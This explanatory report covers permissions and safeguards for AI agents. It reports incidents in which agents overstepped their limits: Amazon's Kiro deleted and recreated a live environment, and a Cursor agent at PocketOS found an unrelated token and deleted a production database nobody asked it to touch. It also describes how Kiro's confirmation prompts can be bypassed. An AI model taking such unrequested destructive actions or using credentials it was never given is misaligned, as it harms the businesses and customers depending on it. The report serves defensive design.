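
Delinea's press release says that 87% of IT leaders reported an AI tool or agent accessing sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Campus Technology describes them as having experienced or suspected such an incident. Clubic adds that about three-quarters of the 87% had confirmed it, which would be about 65% of the whole sample. That is still a lot, but these are managers' own reports, and organisations may differ in what they count as beyond an agent's scope.

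Another vendor's survey, Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), found that 31% of companies' agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and reports that many left working credentials behind. Access can also remain after a supplier closes a product. When Context.ai closed AI Office Suite in March, users no longer had any reason to grant it access, but shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it. Context.ai did not say in its statement whether it cancelled users' tokens at that time.

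### Which remedies would have broken the chain

| Remedy | Vercel breach | Salesloft Drift theft |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator approves each app | Yes, if the administrator had refused this one | Probably not, as companies had chosen Drift |
| Narrower scopes | Possibly, depending on the attacker's route | Would have reduced what each token could export |
| Shorter access tokens | Not if the attacker had a refresh token | No, the attackers had refresh tokens |
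| End date for the whole grant | Only if it fell before the theft | Only if it fell before the theft |
| Inventory of grants | Only if someone had removed this one in time | No, but it would have sped up the response |
| Supplier cancels all tokens after an intrusion | Only if the attacker hadn't yet taken over the account | Yes, but only after at least ten days of theft |
| Stored credentials that nobody can read back | Would have protected the customers' credentials | Would not have covered passwords in support records |

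Of the usual remedies, only administrator approval would clearly have stopped the Vercel breach at its first step. Google already offers it, and an administrator could easily refuse a consumer product that requests access to everything. Approval offers less protection when the company wants the product. An administrator can judge whether a supplier needs access to email, but can't easily tell whether an intruder is already in the supplier's servers, as one was at Salesloft months before the theft.

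Narrower scopes are therefore useful even for approved products. For AI Office Suite, access to only the files the employee picked might have been enough for most documents. If the attacker found a password in the employee's email, omitting the email scope would have stopped the attack at that point. Neither restriction would have protected a password in a file the employee had picked.

An inventory works only if somebody acts on it, and it has to list individual grants as well as suppliers. Context.ai's browser extension had its own OAuth grant for reading Google Drive files, under a different identifier from the app that Vercel told administrators to look for. An administrator who searched only for the identifier Vercel gave could have missed the extension's grant.

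Tokens also have to be cancelled early. Trend Micro dates the attacker's first use of the Google token to March, the month Context.ai found the intrusion. Once the attacker controlled the employee's account, cancelling the token might not have removed them. Help Net Security reports that, similarly, some organisations can revoke an agent's credential at once but need longer to end the session already using it.

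In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed the required process for using AI. A block in Google Workspace is harder to bypass than a written rule requiring approval. An employee could still upload a file to the product by hand. The supplier would then hold a copy of that file, which a thief could steal, but not a token for the employee's work account.

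## An agent working with an engineer's role: Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage involving Kiro, its coding agent. It happened without an attacker, stolen token or hidden instruction. The engineer using Kiro had permissions broad enough to interrupt a service that customers relied on. Amazon blames the engineer's access role for the outage, while some of its employees blame the way the company let the agent use that role.

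### What happened to Cost Explorer

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud, was interrupted in one region (a group of data centres) in mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) dates the interruption only to mid-December.

Most of the detail comes from four people who spoke to the Financial Times. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An environment is the set of servers, settings and other resources that an application runs on. Rebuilding one is an ordinary way to clear a fault in a test system, but when the environment is live (in production), customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

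Amazon confirmed the outage but not all of this account.

| | Employees, according to the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | AI tools were involved by coincidence |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same ones as the engineer | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Second approval | The engineers didn't need one | Mandatory for production access since the incident |
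| Another outage | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer, another coding tool | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon adds that no customer contacted it about the interruption and that no other service was affected. A spokesperson also confirmed to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the outage hit a cost-management feature in one of the two mainland China regions.

Neither side has published the engineer's instruction to Kiro. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* calls the task a minor bug fix, and Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says Kiro used CloudFormation, AWS's service for building environments from templates. Neither article gives a source for its claim, so it is hard to judge how far Kiro strayed from the request.

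### Role or agent

The employees said AWS treated AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but in both incidents the employees described, nobody gave it. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

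Amazon replied that the cause was user error. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that Kiro requests authorization by default.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. If both are right, the outage went roughly like this.

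1. The engineer takes on an AWS role that is broader than it should be.
2. The engineer asks Kiro to make a change, and Kiro works with that role.
3. Kiro decides to delete the environment and create it again.
4. AWS checks whether the role may delete the environment. It may.
5. AWS carries out the deletion, because no colleague has to approve it first.

Amazon attributes the outage to the role Kiro was using, while the employees attribute it to Kiro's choice and the missing approval. These explanations are compatible, since a narrower role, a different choice or a colleague's refusal would each have prevented the outage. The accounts conflict over the second incident. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service" and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements might be true if the incident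 was confined to Amazon's internal systems.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same deletion. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the system would probably have looked for a smaller repair first. The third SaaS assumption relies on this human judgement. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

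The point about authorization is weaker. AWS's *Autopilot*, updated in August 2026, says that, by default, Kiro edits files and completes tasks without asking for approval at each step. But according to AWS's *Privacy and security*, Kiro needs approval before running any terminal command that the user hasn't put on a trusted list. If the same defaults applied in December, Kiro should have asked before running a command to delete the environment.

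An engineer can easily weaken that default, because Kiro checks only how a command begins. If an engineer trusts every command that starts with "npm", a common tool for installing code, Kiro can delete AWS resources without asking by adding the deletion to the end of an npm command. The command-line version also has a mode that skips confirmation entirely. AWS's *Security considerations* warns against using that mode in production and tells users they are responsible for everything Kiro does. Amazon hasn't disclosed the engineer's settings, but if the engineers let Kiro work without intervening, as the senior employee said, the default gave little protection.

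Confirmation prompts also don't change the agent's permissions. AWS says Kiro has the same access in its default and supervised modes, which differ only in how the user reviews the work.

Amazon has a commercial interest in its version because it sells Kiro and had set a goal of 80% weekly use for its own staff, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The employees were anonymous, so their account is harder to check. But even by Amazon's account, a misconfigured role was enough to cause the outage, which means nothing else was reliably limiting what Kiro could do.

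### A second person's approval

After the incident, AWS trained staff and made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

The protection from peer review also depends on whether the colleague approves access or each change. If a colleague approves the engineer's access to production for an afternoon, Kiro can still delete an environment during that time, whereas a colleague who approves each change sees the deletion before it happens. Amazon's wording suggests that the colleague approves access, though AWS may require both.

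Having a colleague review each change would probably have stopped this outage, since a proposal to delete a live system is easy to recognise as dangerous. It is also safer than asking the engineer to confirm, because the colleague isn't waiting for the agent to finish. The main problem is the time it takes. If an agent proposes 40 production changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, the colleague spends three hours and 20 minutes a day on them. Quinn, who writes about AWS, objects that Amazon has been laying off the people this work requires. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026.

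Reviewers may also stop paying attention. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who said that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in December 2026 that having people approve agents' actions one by one limits the technology's usefulness. AWS's alternative, Greenlight, derives rules from a company's processes and security policies and enforces them outside the agent.

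Accounts differ on whether Amazon's retail business also added approvals. After several outages on the shopping site in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day period in which every change to 335 critical systems needs two reviews. This would fit Amazon's denial if the reviews apply whether or not an engineer used AI.

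Amazon linked only one of those retail incidents to AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A second engineer who consulted the same wiki might well have approved the same mistake.

### How high the ceiling is

Delegated access is limited by the user's own permissions, and an OAuth grant can limit it further with scopes. Kiro's arrangement was looser because the agent worked directly with an engineer's role, without scopes, so only the role's permissions limited what it could do.

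AWS promotes this ceiling as a protection for shared agents. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which each request includes information about the employee, such as their department. The databases and applications behind the agent check this information, so a salesperson can't get finance records through the agent, however they word the prompt. This design would not have protected Cost Explorer, because the engineer's role already allowed the deletion.

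AWS now advises its customers to avoid the arrangement behind the Cost Explorer outage. Its *Agent identity and permission management* recommends keeping agents' permissions separate from people's, and AWS lists reusing a person's credentials or role for an agent among common mistakes. AWS also tells customers on its security blog to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. Garman wrote in November 2026 that an agent should "at most" inherit an employee's permissions and that many jobs would need narrower access, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). The following month, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) says will give every agent its own verifiable identity.

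### How many permissions people use

An agent limited to an employee's permissions can still have broad access, because employees hold far more permissions than they use. Two security companies, Oso and Cyera, measured this gap. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions, an average of 1,500 per worker. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of those permissions.

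A permission counts as used if the worker uses it even once. Someone who has permission to read 1,000 documents and opens one has used that permission. Oso measured access to records separately and found that workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data available to them.

The 96% figure for unused permissions is easy to confuse with Oso's finding that only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications. Oso also found that those who do use 17% of their permissions there. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) uses 96% as the figure for unused permissions, but then describes "the other 96" as workers who never open the application. These can't be the same measurement, because if 4% of workers each used 17% of their permissions and everyone held the same number, total use would be about 0.7%, not 4%. The difference is probably due to a few applications, such as email,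 that have far more active users than most.

An employee who gives an agent their access to an application probably uses that application. If they have 100 permissions, 17 is therefore a better estimate of how many they use than the overall average of 4. An agent that inherits all 100 has about six times as many permissions as the employee uses, compared with 25 times under the overall average. Graham Neray, Oso's chief executive, also chooses 17 out of 100 for his example.

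An unused permission may still be necessary. A task that happens once a year has about a one-in-four chance of falling within a given 90-day period, so the permission for it would usually count as unused. The permission to restore a backup might go unused for years and still be essential. A used permission can also be too broad. An engineer who deletes one test environment has used the permission to delete environments, even if that permission also covers production.

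Both companies sell products for controlling this kind of access, and the data comes from organisations that had already invested in such tools. Neray's company says the gap at an average business is "almost certainly worse", which is plausible, but it didn't measure this. The study also observed people, not agents. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) predicts that agents will exercise every capability they have, but the data doesn't support this. An agent fixing a bug has no reason to try all 100 permissions, and the danger is that it can use any of them when it makes a bad choice.

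The broad finding is still credible because it resembles an earlier one. Microsoft (2021) examined more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their cloud permissions. This earlier study also casts doubt on Oso's belief that it was the first to study how permissions are used in practice.

### Whether better roles would be enough

Amazon's reply implies that companies should fix their roles, for both people and agents. There are good reasons to do this. If the engineer's role had excluded deleting that environment, then Kiro, the engineer, or a thief with the engineer's password could not have used the role to delete it. Companies could probably remove many unused permissions without anyone noticing.

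But roles have been too broad for decades, and even AWS, which sells one of the most widely used systems for managing roles, had a role that was broader than expected. Companies also have a reason to grant extra permissions, since an employee who lacks one has to stop work and ask for it.

Even a well-designed role covers a person's whole job, while an agent is usually doing one task. Suppose a company trims an employee's 100 permissions to the 17 they use, then gives an agent the same role to fix a bug. If the fix needs three permissions, the agent has 14 it doesn't need, and one of them might let it delete the live system.

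Nolan describes a clearer example. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update his own website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete, and it erased the database, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. Because he owned the site, he had good reason to hold permission to delete it, and a review of his role would have found no permissions to remove. He later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

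Giving the agent a separate, narrower role is therefore better than tidying up one it shares with the engineer. The engineer could keep the permission to delete environments, while the agent could read logs and propose changes but not delete anything in production. AWS also offers two labels that let a policy distinguish actions by people from actions by agents that work through MCP servers. A company could use these labels to block deletions by the agent while allowing the engineer's. This rule probably wouldn't stop a coding agent that runs commands in a terminal with the engineer's credentials, because those requests don't pass through an MCP server.

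The company also has to keep the engineer's credentials out of the agent's reach. AWS warns in its documentation that Kiro may be able to read AWS credentials and configuration files on the user's machine. A narrow role offers little protection if the agent can find a more powerful credential in a file, as happened when a coding agent deleted a database belonging to the software company PocketOS.

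## An agent that found a token: the PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent used a token that it had found in a file and that nobody had given it, whereas Kiro had worked with an engineer's role.

The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on Railway, a company that hosts applications and their data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Railway have each described the deletion, and they agree on most of what happened. The agent also wrote an explanation when Crane asked for one, but the explanation is poor evidence of why it acted that way.

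### From a staging task to a production database

The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. The next day, Crane gave roughly the following account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
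3. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool.
4. It sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the volume's identifier and the command to delete it.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

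Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups that Railway kept with the volume, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, car rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping these companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, came four days after the deletion. It confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and deleted the volume with one call. The request looked to Railway like any other from a script with a valid token.

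Neither account establishes why the agent chose to delete a volume. The agent told Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this explanation a confession. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, chief executive of the security company Keeper, also treats it as revealing.

The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, objects that when a language model is asked to explain itself, it produces a plausible answer from the text in its context. Here, that text included the rules and Crane's question. The objection is sound, because the model could have written the same explanation even if something else had led to the call. Text the model wrote before the call would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include any.

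The explanation fits how Railway's API works. The agent's request named a volume but no environment, and Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its instance in a particular environment. The two are easy to confuse, but that doesn't show that the agent confused them.

It is also unclear whether anyone had a chance to stop the command. Crane says that PocketOS had given Cursor explicit safety rules, but doesn't say whether Cursor needed approval to run terminal commands. The Daily WTF blames PocketOS for switching off Cursor's protections, but the setting it describes covers calls through outside MCP servers, and this agent sent its request from a terminal.

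### What each kind of Railway token can do

Railway's *Public API* describes four kinds of access. A workspace is a team's group of projects, and each project can have several environments, such as staging and production.

| Kind of access | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if it was for the workspace with the database |
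| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if it was for production, but not if it was for staging |
| OAuth grant | The workspaces or projects the user picks, as a viewer, member or admin | Yes as an admin, probably not as a viewer |

Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, but none lets a customer choose which operations to allow. Scytale's *Railway*, the compliance company's guide to connecting its service with Railway, also says that the tokens have no permission scopes and inherit their creator's access.

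Customers have little control over which operations a token allows. In a September 2026 complaint, *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, the customer 0xsikipon reports that a project token can create and delete volumes but can't rename them. The request to rename a volume doesn't include its environment, so Railway can't check it against the token's limits and refuses it. A script that renames volumes therefore needs a workspace or account token, which gives it access to much more.

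OAuth limits operations only by role. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin levels, with no scope for managing domains alone. The user grants access to workspaces or projects rather than individual environments, so a grant for one project can cover both staging and production. A project token can be limited to staging, but not to harmless operations.

### Who misunderstood the token

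Crane believed the token could only manage domains, because PocketOS had created it for that purpose. Crane writes that Railway didn't warn that the token could also delete volumes, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if it had known. Abdelwahab says the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of access clear, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than its job required.

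The current process for creating a token suggests how this could happen. The customer picks a workspace from a menu, and picking "No workspace" creates an account token. A customer could easily read that as the option with the least access. At least one other customer, jjao in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, had not realised that workspace and account tokens were different, and solved the problem by following advice to use an account token.

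Both sides overstate their case about the alternative tokens. Crane says every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, but a project token for staging could not have deleted the production database. Abdelwahab says "the right scope existed", which would be true if the only aim was to keep the token out of other projects. But PocketOS needed to manage the domains of a live service, so the narrowest token for the job would probably have been a project token for production. If the database was in the same environment, the agent could have deleted it with that token too.

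The Daily WTF reached the same conclusion after creating a project token. The first SaaS assumption, that a company can know in advance what access a program needs, was true here. PocketOS knew it wanted to add and remove domains, but Railway had no way to grant only that access.

### Why the API deleted at once

When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it and sent an email with a link to restore it. A deletion through the API took effect immediately.

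Railway already knew about this difference between the API and the dashboard. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer used the same API command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the one with the production data. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so there may not have been one involved.

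Railway's command-line tool also has protections that the API lacked. In the published code for version 5.6.1, the tool asks for confirmation before deleting a volume. A script running the command must include an option that skips the question, plus a security code if the user has two-factor sign-in on. An agent can add the option itself, but would normally need a person to supply the code. The PocketOS agent avoided these checks by calling the API directly.

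This arrangement made sense for SaaS. A person using a dashboard may click the wrong thing, so Railway gave people time to change their minds. A programmer who writes a script to call the API has probably tested it and wants it to run without interruption. Railway was relying on the second SaaS assumption, that fixed code makes a program's use of its access predictable. An agent can make a mistake as suddenly as a person using a dashboard, but it uses the same API as a script.

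Crane wants APIs to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one by email or text message, for destructive operations. Crane also suggests requiring the volume's name to be typed, but this would offer much less protection because an agent can look up the name and send it. The Daily WTF is sceptical of such checks because most cloud providers don't have them, and argues that companies should instead use tokens with narrow permissions and store them safely.

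Delaying permanent deletion avoids much of this disagreement. A script that deletes an old test volume every night can't answer a text message, but it can continue as soon as Railway accepts the deletion, while the volume stays recoverable for another two days.

### The recovery

Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data over the weekend or soon after. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, says Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, says Monday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also shows Crane's message dated Monday. Time zones might explain the difference.

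Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes, although TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* says it took up to an hour. Both figures count only from when Cooper got involved. Customers had been without their recent records since Friday afternoon.

The accounts also differ on what happened to the backups. Crane said that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data and that they were gone. Abdelwahab says that the API's deletion made backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. Railway restored the data, so at least one copy must have survived. But PocketOS couldn't see or restore it without Railway's help, so for more than a day it was of no use.

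### What Railway changed

Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it delays deletion of the backups. Railway hasn't updated its documentation to match. *Backups* still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and in August the API guide still described volume deletion as permanent.

Abdelwahab also promised to review how customers create tokens. In its authentication instructions, Railway now tells agents to choose the narrowest token for the job. But it still offers only the same three types, and customers can't choose which operations a token allows. An instruction to an agent can also fail, as Cursor's safety rules did.

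Railway (2026) had launched the third measure, an MCP server with seven tools, on 17 April, a week before the deletion. Abdelwahab recommends it because users sign in through a browser, choose which projects the agent can reach, and don't have to leave a token on disk. This is better than keeping a permanent account token in a file. If someone withdraws the agent's access, the access token stops working within an hour.

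Abdelwahab's claim that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. Railway now lists about 60 tools for the server, including ones for deleting a database's backups and resetting its password. Another tool passes a plain-language request to Railway's own agent. Railway marks destructive tools so that programs such as Cursor can ask the user before running them, but this works only if the program acts on the mark.

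The default way to connect has also changed, and now uses the engineer's existing command-line login, without a second sign-in or a choice of projects. In version 5.6.1, Railway's code requested admin access to workspaces and projects for this login, which the command-line tool saves on the machine. According to Railway's *Login & Tokens*, refresh tokens last one year, and each replacement starts a new year. If this applies to the command-line login, an agent that can read the saved session may find a credential almost as powerful as the one in PocketOS's file. Railway still offers separate browser sign-in, which avoids leaving that session on the machine.

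According to *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a program can't use an OAuth grant to create a project token, even if the program has admin access. Railway blocks this because the token would keep working after the user withdrew the grant.

### Access that nobody assigned

Cooper told ABC News that the customer's agent had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane and Abdelwahab both said the agent had found the token. The difference matters because access reviews start from what a company has granted.

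If PocketOS had kept an accurate inventory before the deletion, it might have listed a coding agent with access to staging and a domain script with a Railway token. A reviewer could reasonably have approved both. The fourth SaaS assumption, that a company can review each connection separately, fails here because the agent could read the script's token. An ordinary program on the same machine could also have read the token, but it would not have looked for it unless its developer had written it to do so.

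The inventory would also have had to record what the token could do, because an entry that listed only what PocketOS used it for ("domains") would have seemed harmless.

Aaron Rose of Check Point, another security company, told ITPro that each agent needs its own account with minimal permissions. This is good advice, but it wouldn't have been enough to prevent the deletion, because an agent with an account limited to staging could still have found and used the domain token.

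A more useful inventory would start with the machine where the agent runs. A company can search the files, settings and saved logins the agent can read, and count every credential it finds as part of the agent's access. If an engineer's laptop holds the agent's staging password, a domain token and a saved Railway login, the agent has three credentials, although the company assigned it only one. The company has to repeat the search, because an engineer may save another token the next day.

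### Remedies that work when the agent is wrong

According to Crane, Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's rules both told the agent not to take destructive actions, but it deleted the volume anyway. Other measures would have helped regardless of what the model decided.

The most direct safeguard is to keep credentials where the agent can't read them. PocketOS could have run the agent in an isolated environment with only the staging files, and kept the domain token in a separate store that only the domain script could open. The agent would then have had to stop at the mismatch or find a solution within staging. GitHub's design similarly keeps keys out of the agent's container. This separation is somewhat less convenient for engineers, who like agents to work in the same folders and sessions as they do.

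Narrower tokens would help if an agent still found a credential. A token limited to certain resources could have worked in staging but not in production. A token limited to certain operations could have changed production domains but not deleted a volume. Companies need both limits, because an agent with access to only one database can still delete it, and one that can only change domains could still take the wrong website offline.

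Some tasks require an agent to delete things, and neither kind of limit prevents it from deleting the wrong one. Delaying the deletion helps in that case. PocketOS discovered the problem within minutes, so with a 48-hour delay it could have restored the volume that afternoon and lost hardly any bookings.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 18:00 on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 18:00 on Sunday, 15 hours before the staff return at 09:00 on Monday. An email warning would help if anyone read it over the weekend. The same token must also not allow the agent to end the delay early.

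Railway's delay covers the deletion of a volume, but an agent can also destroy the data inside a volume without deleting it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, describes losing a production database through a command to the database itself. The volume was still there, so Railway had no deletion to undo, and the customer asked for a disaster backup. Companies therefore also need backups that an agent can't delete with any credential it can reach, preferably with a different supplier. The copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was missing three months of bookings, whereas a daily backup would have been missing at most a day of them.

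None of this helps when the harm is disclosure. Noma's demonstration agent posted a private file in a public comment, and deleting the comment wouldn't undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read it. Limits on such actions have to apply before the agent acts.

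## Deriving permission from the task: PAUTH, MiniScope and Progent

PocketOS needed a token that could only manage web domains, and Railway didn't offer one. Even such a token would have covered every domain PocketOS owned for as long as it was valid, because it would have permitted a kind of operation rather than a particular job. Several research groups want to derive an agent's permissions from the user's latest request, so that the agent can access only what that task requires. This approach, called task-scoped authorization, drops the first SaaS assumption, that a company can know in advance what access a program needs, because the system decides on permissions only after receiving a request.

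### Transfers in general and one transfer in particular

The most ambitious proposal is PAUTH (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), from March 2026. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. With an ordinary OAuth scope, the bank can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers. If the user says yes, the agent can send any amount to anyone, even though the user specified both the amount and the recipient.

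Sharma and colleagues argue that banks can't solve the problem by offering narrower scopes, such as one for transfers of up to $500, because there are too many combinations of payee, amount and account. Some values are also unknown when the user gives permission. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

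PAUTH also distinguishes authorization from access control. An access control rule applies to every task, such as a $500 limit on each payment, whereas authorization determines what an agent may do for a particular user on a particular task. With only the $500 rule, an agent told to pay $100 could pay $499. Claude's blocked tools and the roles that Entra forbids for agents are access control in this sense. A company using PAUTH still needs access control rules, because a user may ask for something the company doesn't allow.

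### Paying the electricity bill

Suppose a user types, "Pay this month's electricity bill from my current account." The bill is £84, and both the bank and the electricity company use PAUTH.

1. The user digitally signs the request, including the account numbers it refers to, so the agent can't change it. A proxy program sends it to both companies with a list of the tools they offer.
2. The bank's own language model translates the request into a short program that gets this month's bill and transfers that amount to the electricity company. The model sees only the request and the tool descriptions, so hidden instructions in an email or web page can't reach it.
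3. The bank doesn't run this program. Ordinary code extracts from it a description of the one call the bank should expect, which is a transfer from the current account to the electricity company for whatever amount the billing tool returns. Sharma and colleagues call this description a natural-language slice.
4. The agent asks the electricity company for the bill. The company returns the figure of £84 with a record of where it came from, and signs both.
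5. The agent asks the bank to transfer £84 and attaches the signed figure. The bank checks the signature, account, payee and amount, then pays.

If the agent tries to transfer £840, or to pay somebody else, the call doesn't match the slice, and the bank asks the user about that specific payment. The bank does this whether a hidden instruction, malware or a mistake caused the difference. The slice can also include conditions, so if the user had written "only if it's under £100", the bank would check that too.

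The table compares this with a bank that offers an OAuth scope for making transfers.

| | OAuth scope for transfers | PAUTH |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Anyone the bank lets the user pay | The electricity company |
| Amount | Anything within the bank's limits | £84 |
| Account | Any account the grant covers | The current account |
| Expiry | When the grant ends, perhaps months later | When the task ends |

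PAUTH's expiry is less certain than the other three limits. Sharma and colleagues say that no permission remains after the task, but they don't describe a step that marks a payment as made. An agent that sent the same request twice might pass the check both times, unless the bank itself blocked duplicates.

Many bills are also harder to check than this one. If the bill is a PDF attached to an email, the bank has no signed figure. PAUTH treats anything a model has to read from a document as unpredictable, so the bank would ask the user. The agent can avoid this by reading the PDF first and rewriting the request as "Pay £84 to the electricity company", with the new details highlighted for the user to check and sign. But the user has to spot a forged bill.

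### What services must add, and how PAUTH performed

In PAUTH, each service checks the agent's calls itself. To do this, an MCP server adds a software library with one configuration call and keeps its existing tools unchanged. The service also needs a language model, a key for signing its answers and the public keys of the other services.

Each service also receives the whole request, so if the user adds "and tell my solicitor I've paid", the bank learns about the solicitor. Sharma and colleagues accept this loss of privacy because a service can't check an agent's actions against a task it hasn't received.

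PAUTH's evaluation used 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. Of these, 95 were adapted from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do simulated tasks and may encounter hidden instructions. The tests included the correct calls for each task, plus 634 incorrect calls that changed an amount or payee, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main tests, and three other models did it for some of the tasks.

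After the researchers reworded the vague tasks, PAUTH let all 100 tasks through and stopped all 634 incorrect calls. With the original wording, it still stopped every incorrect call, but only 71 tasks finished without a question to the user. For example, one original task was to update next month's rent payment, but it didn't include the new amount. The second result is probably a better guide to ordinary use, because people often leave out such details.

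Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to do its own. Sharma and colleagues don't report the delay in seconds. Once the slice is correct, ordinary code refuses anything that differs from it, so the perfect score against incorrect calls is not very surprising. The test mainly shows that current models can translate clear requests accurately.

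### MiniScope chooses from existing scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that uses the OAuth scopes services already offer. The agent first submits a list of the tool calls it plans to make. MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that covers them and asks the user for any that haven't already been granted. The user can refuse, or allow them once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real access tokens away from the agent and forwards only the calls that the user's permissions cover.

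Choosing the smallest set of scopes is difficult because many API methods work with more than one scope. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods do.

- The first scope permits A and two other methods.
- The second permits B and another two.
- The third permits A, B and three others.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call gives the agent six methods, but the third scope alone gives it only five.

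MiniScope solves this as an integer linear program. Each scope *v* has a variable *x*(*v*), which is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*) over all scopes, where cost(*v*) is the number of methods *v* permits. At least one selected scope must cover each call.

This is a crude measure of risk, since a scope that only deletes mailboxes would be rated less risky than one that reads ten harmless settings. Developers can substitute a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. If one set gives access to contacts and another of the same size gives access to files, the count gives no reason to prefer either.

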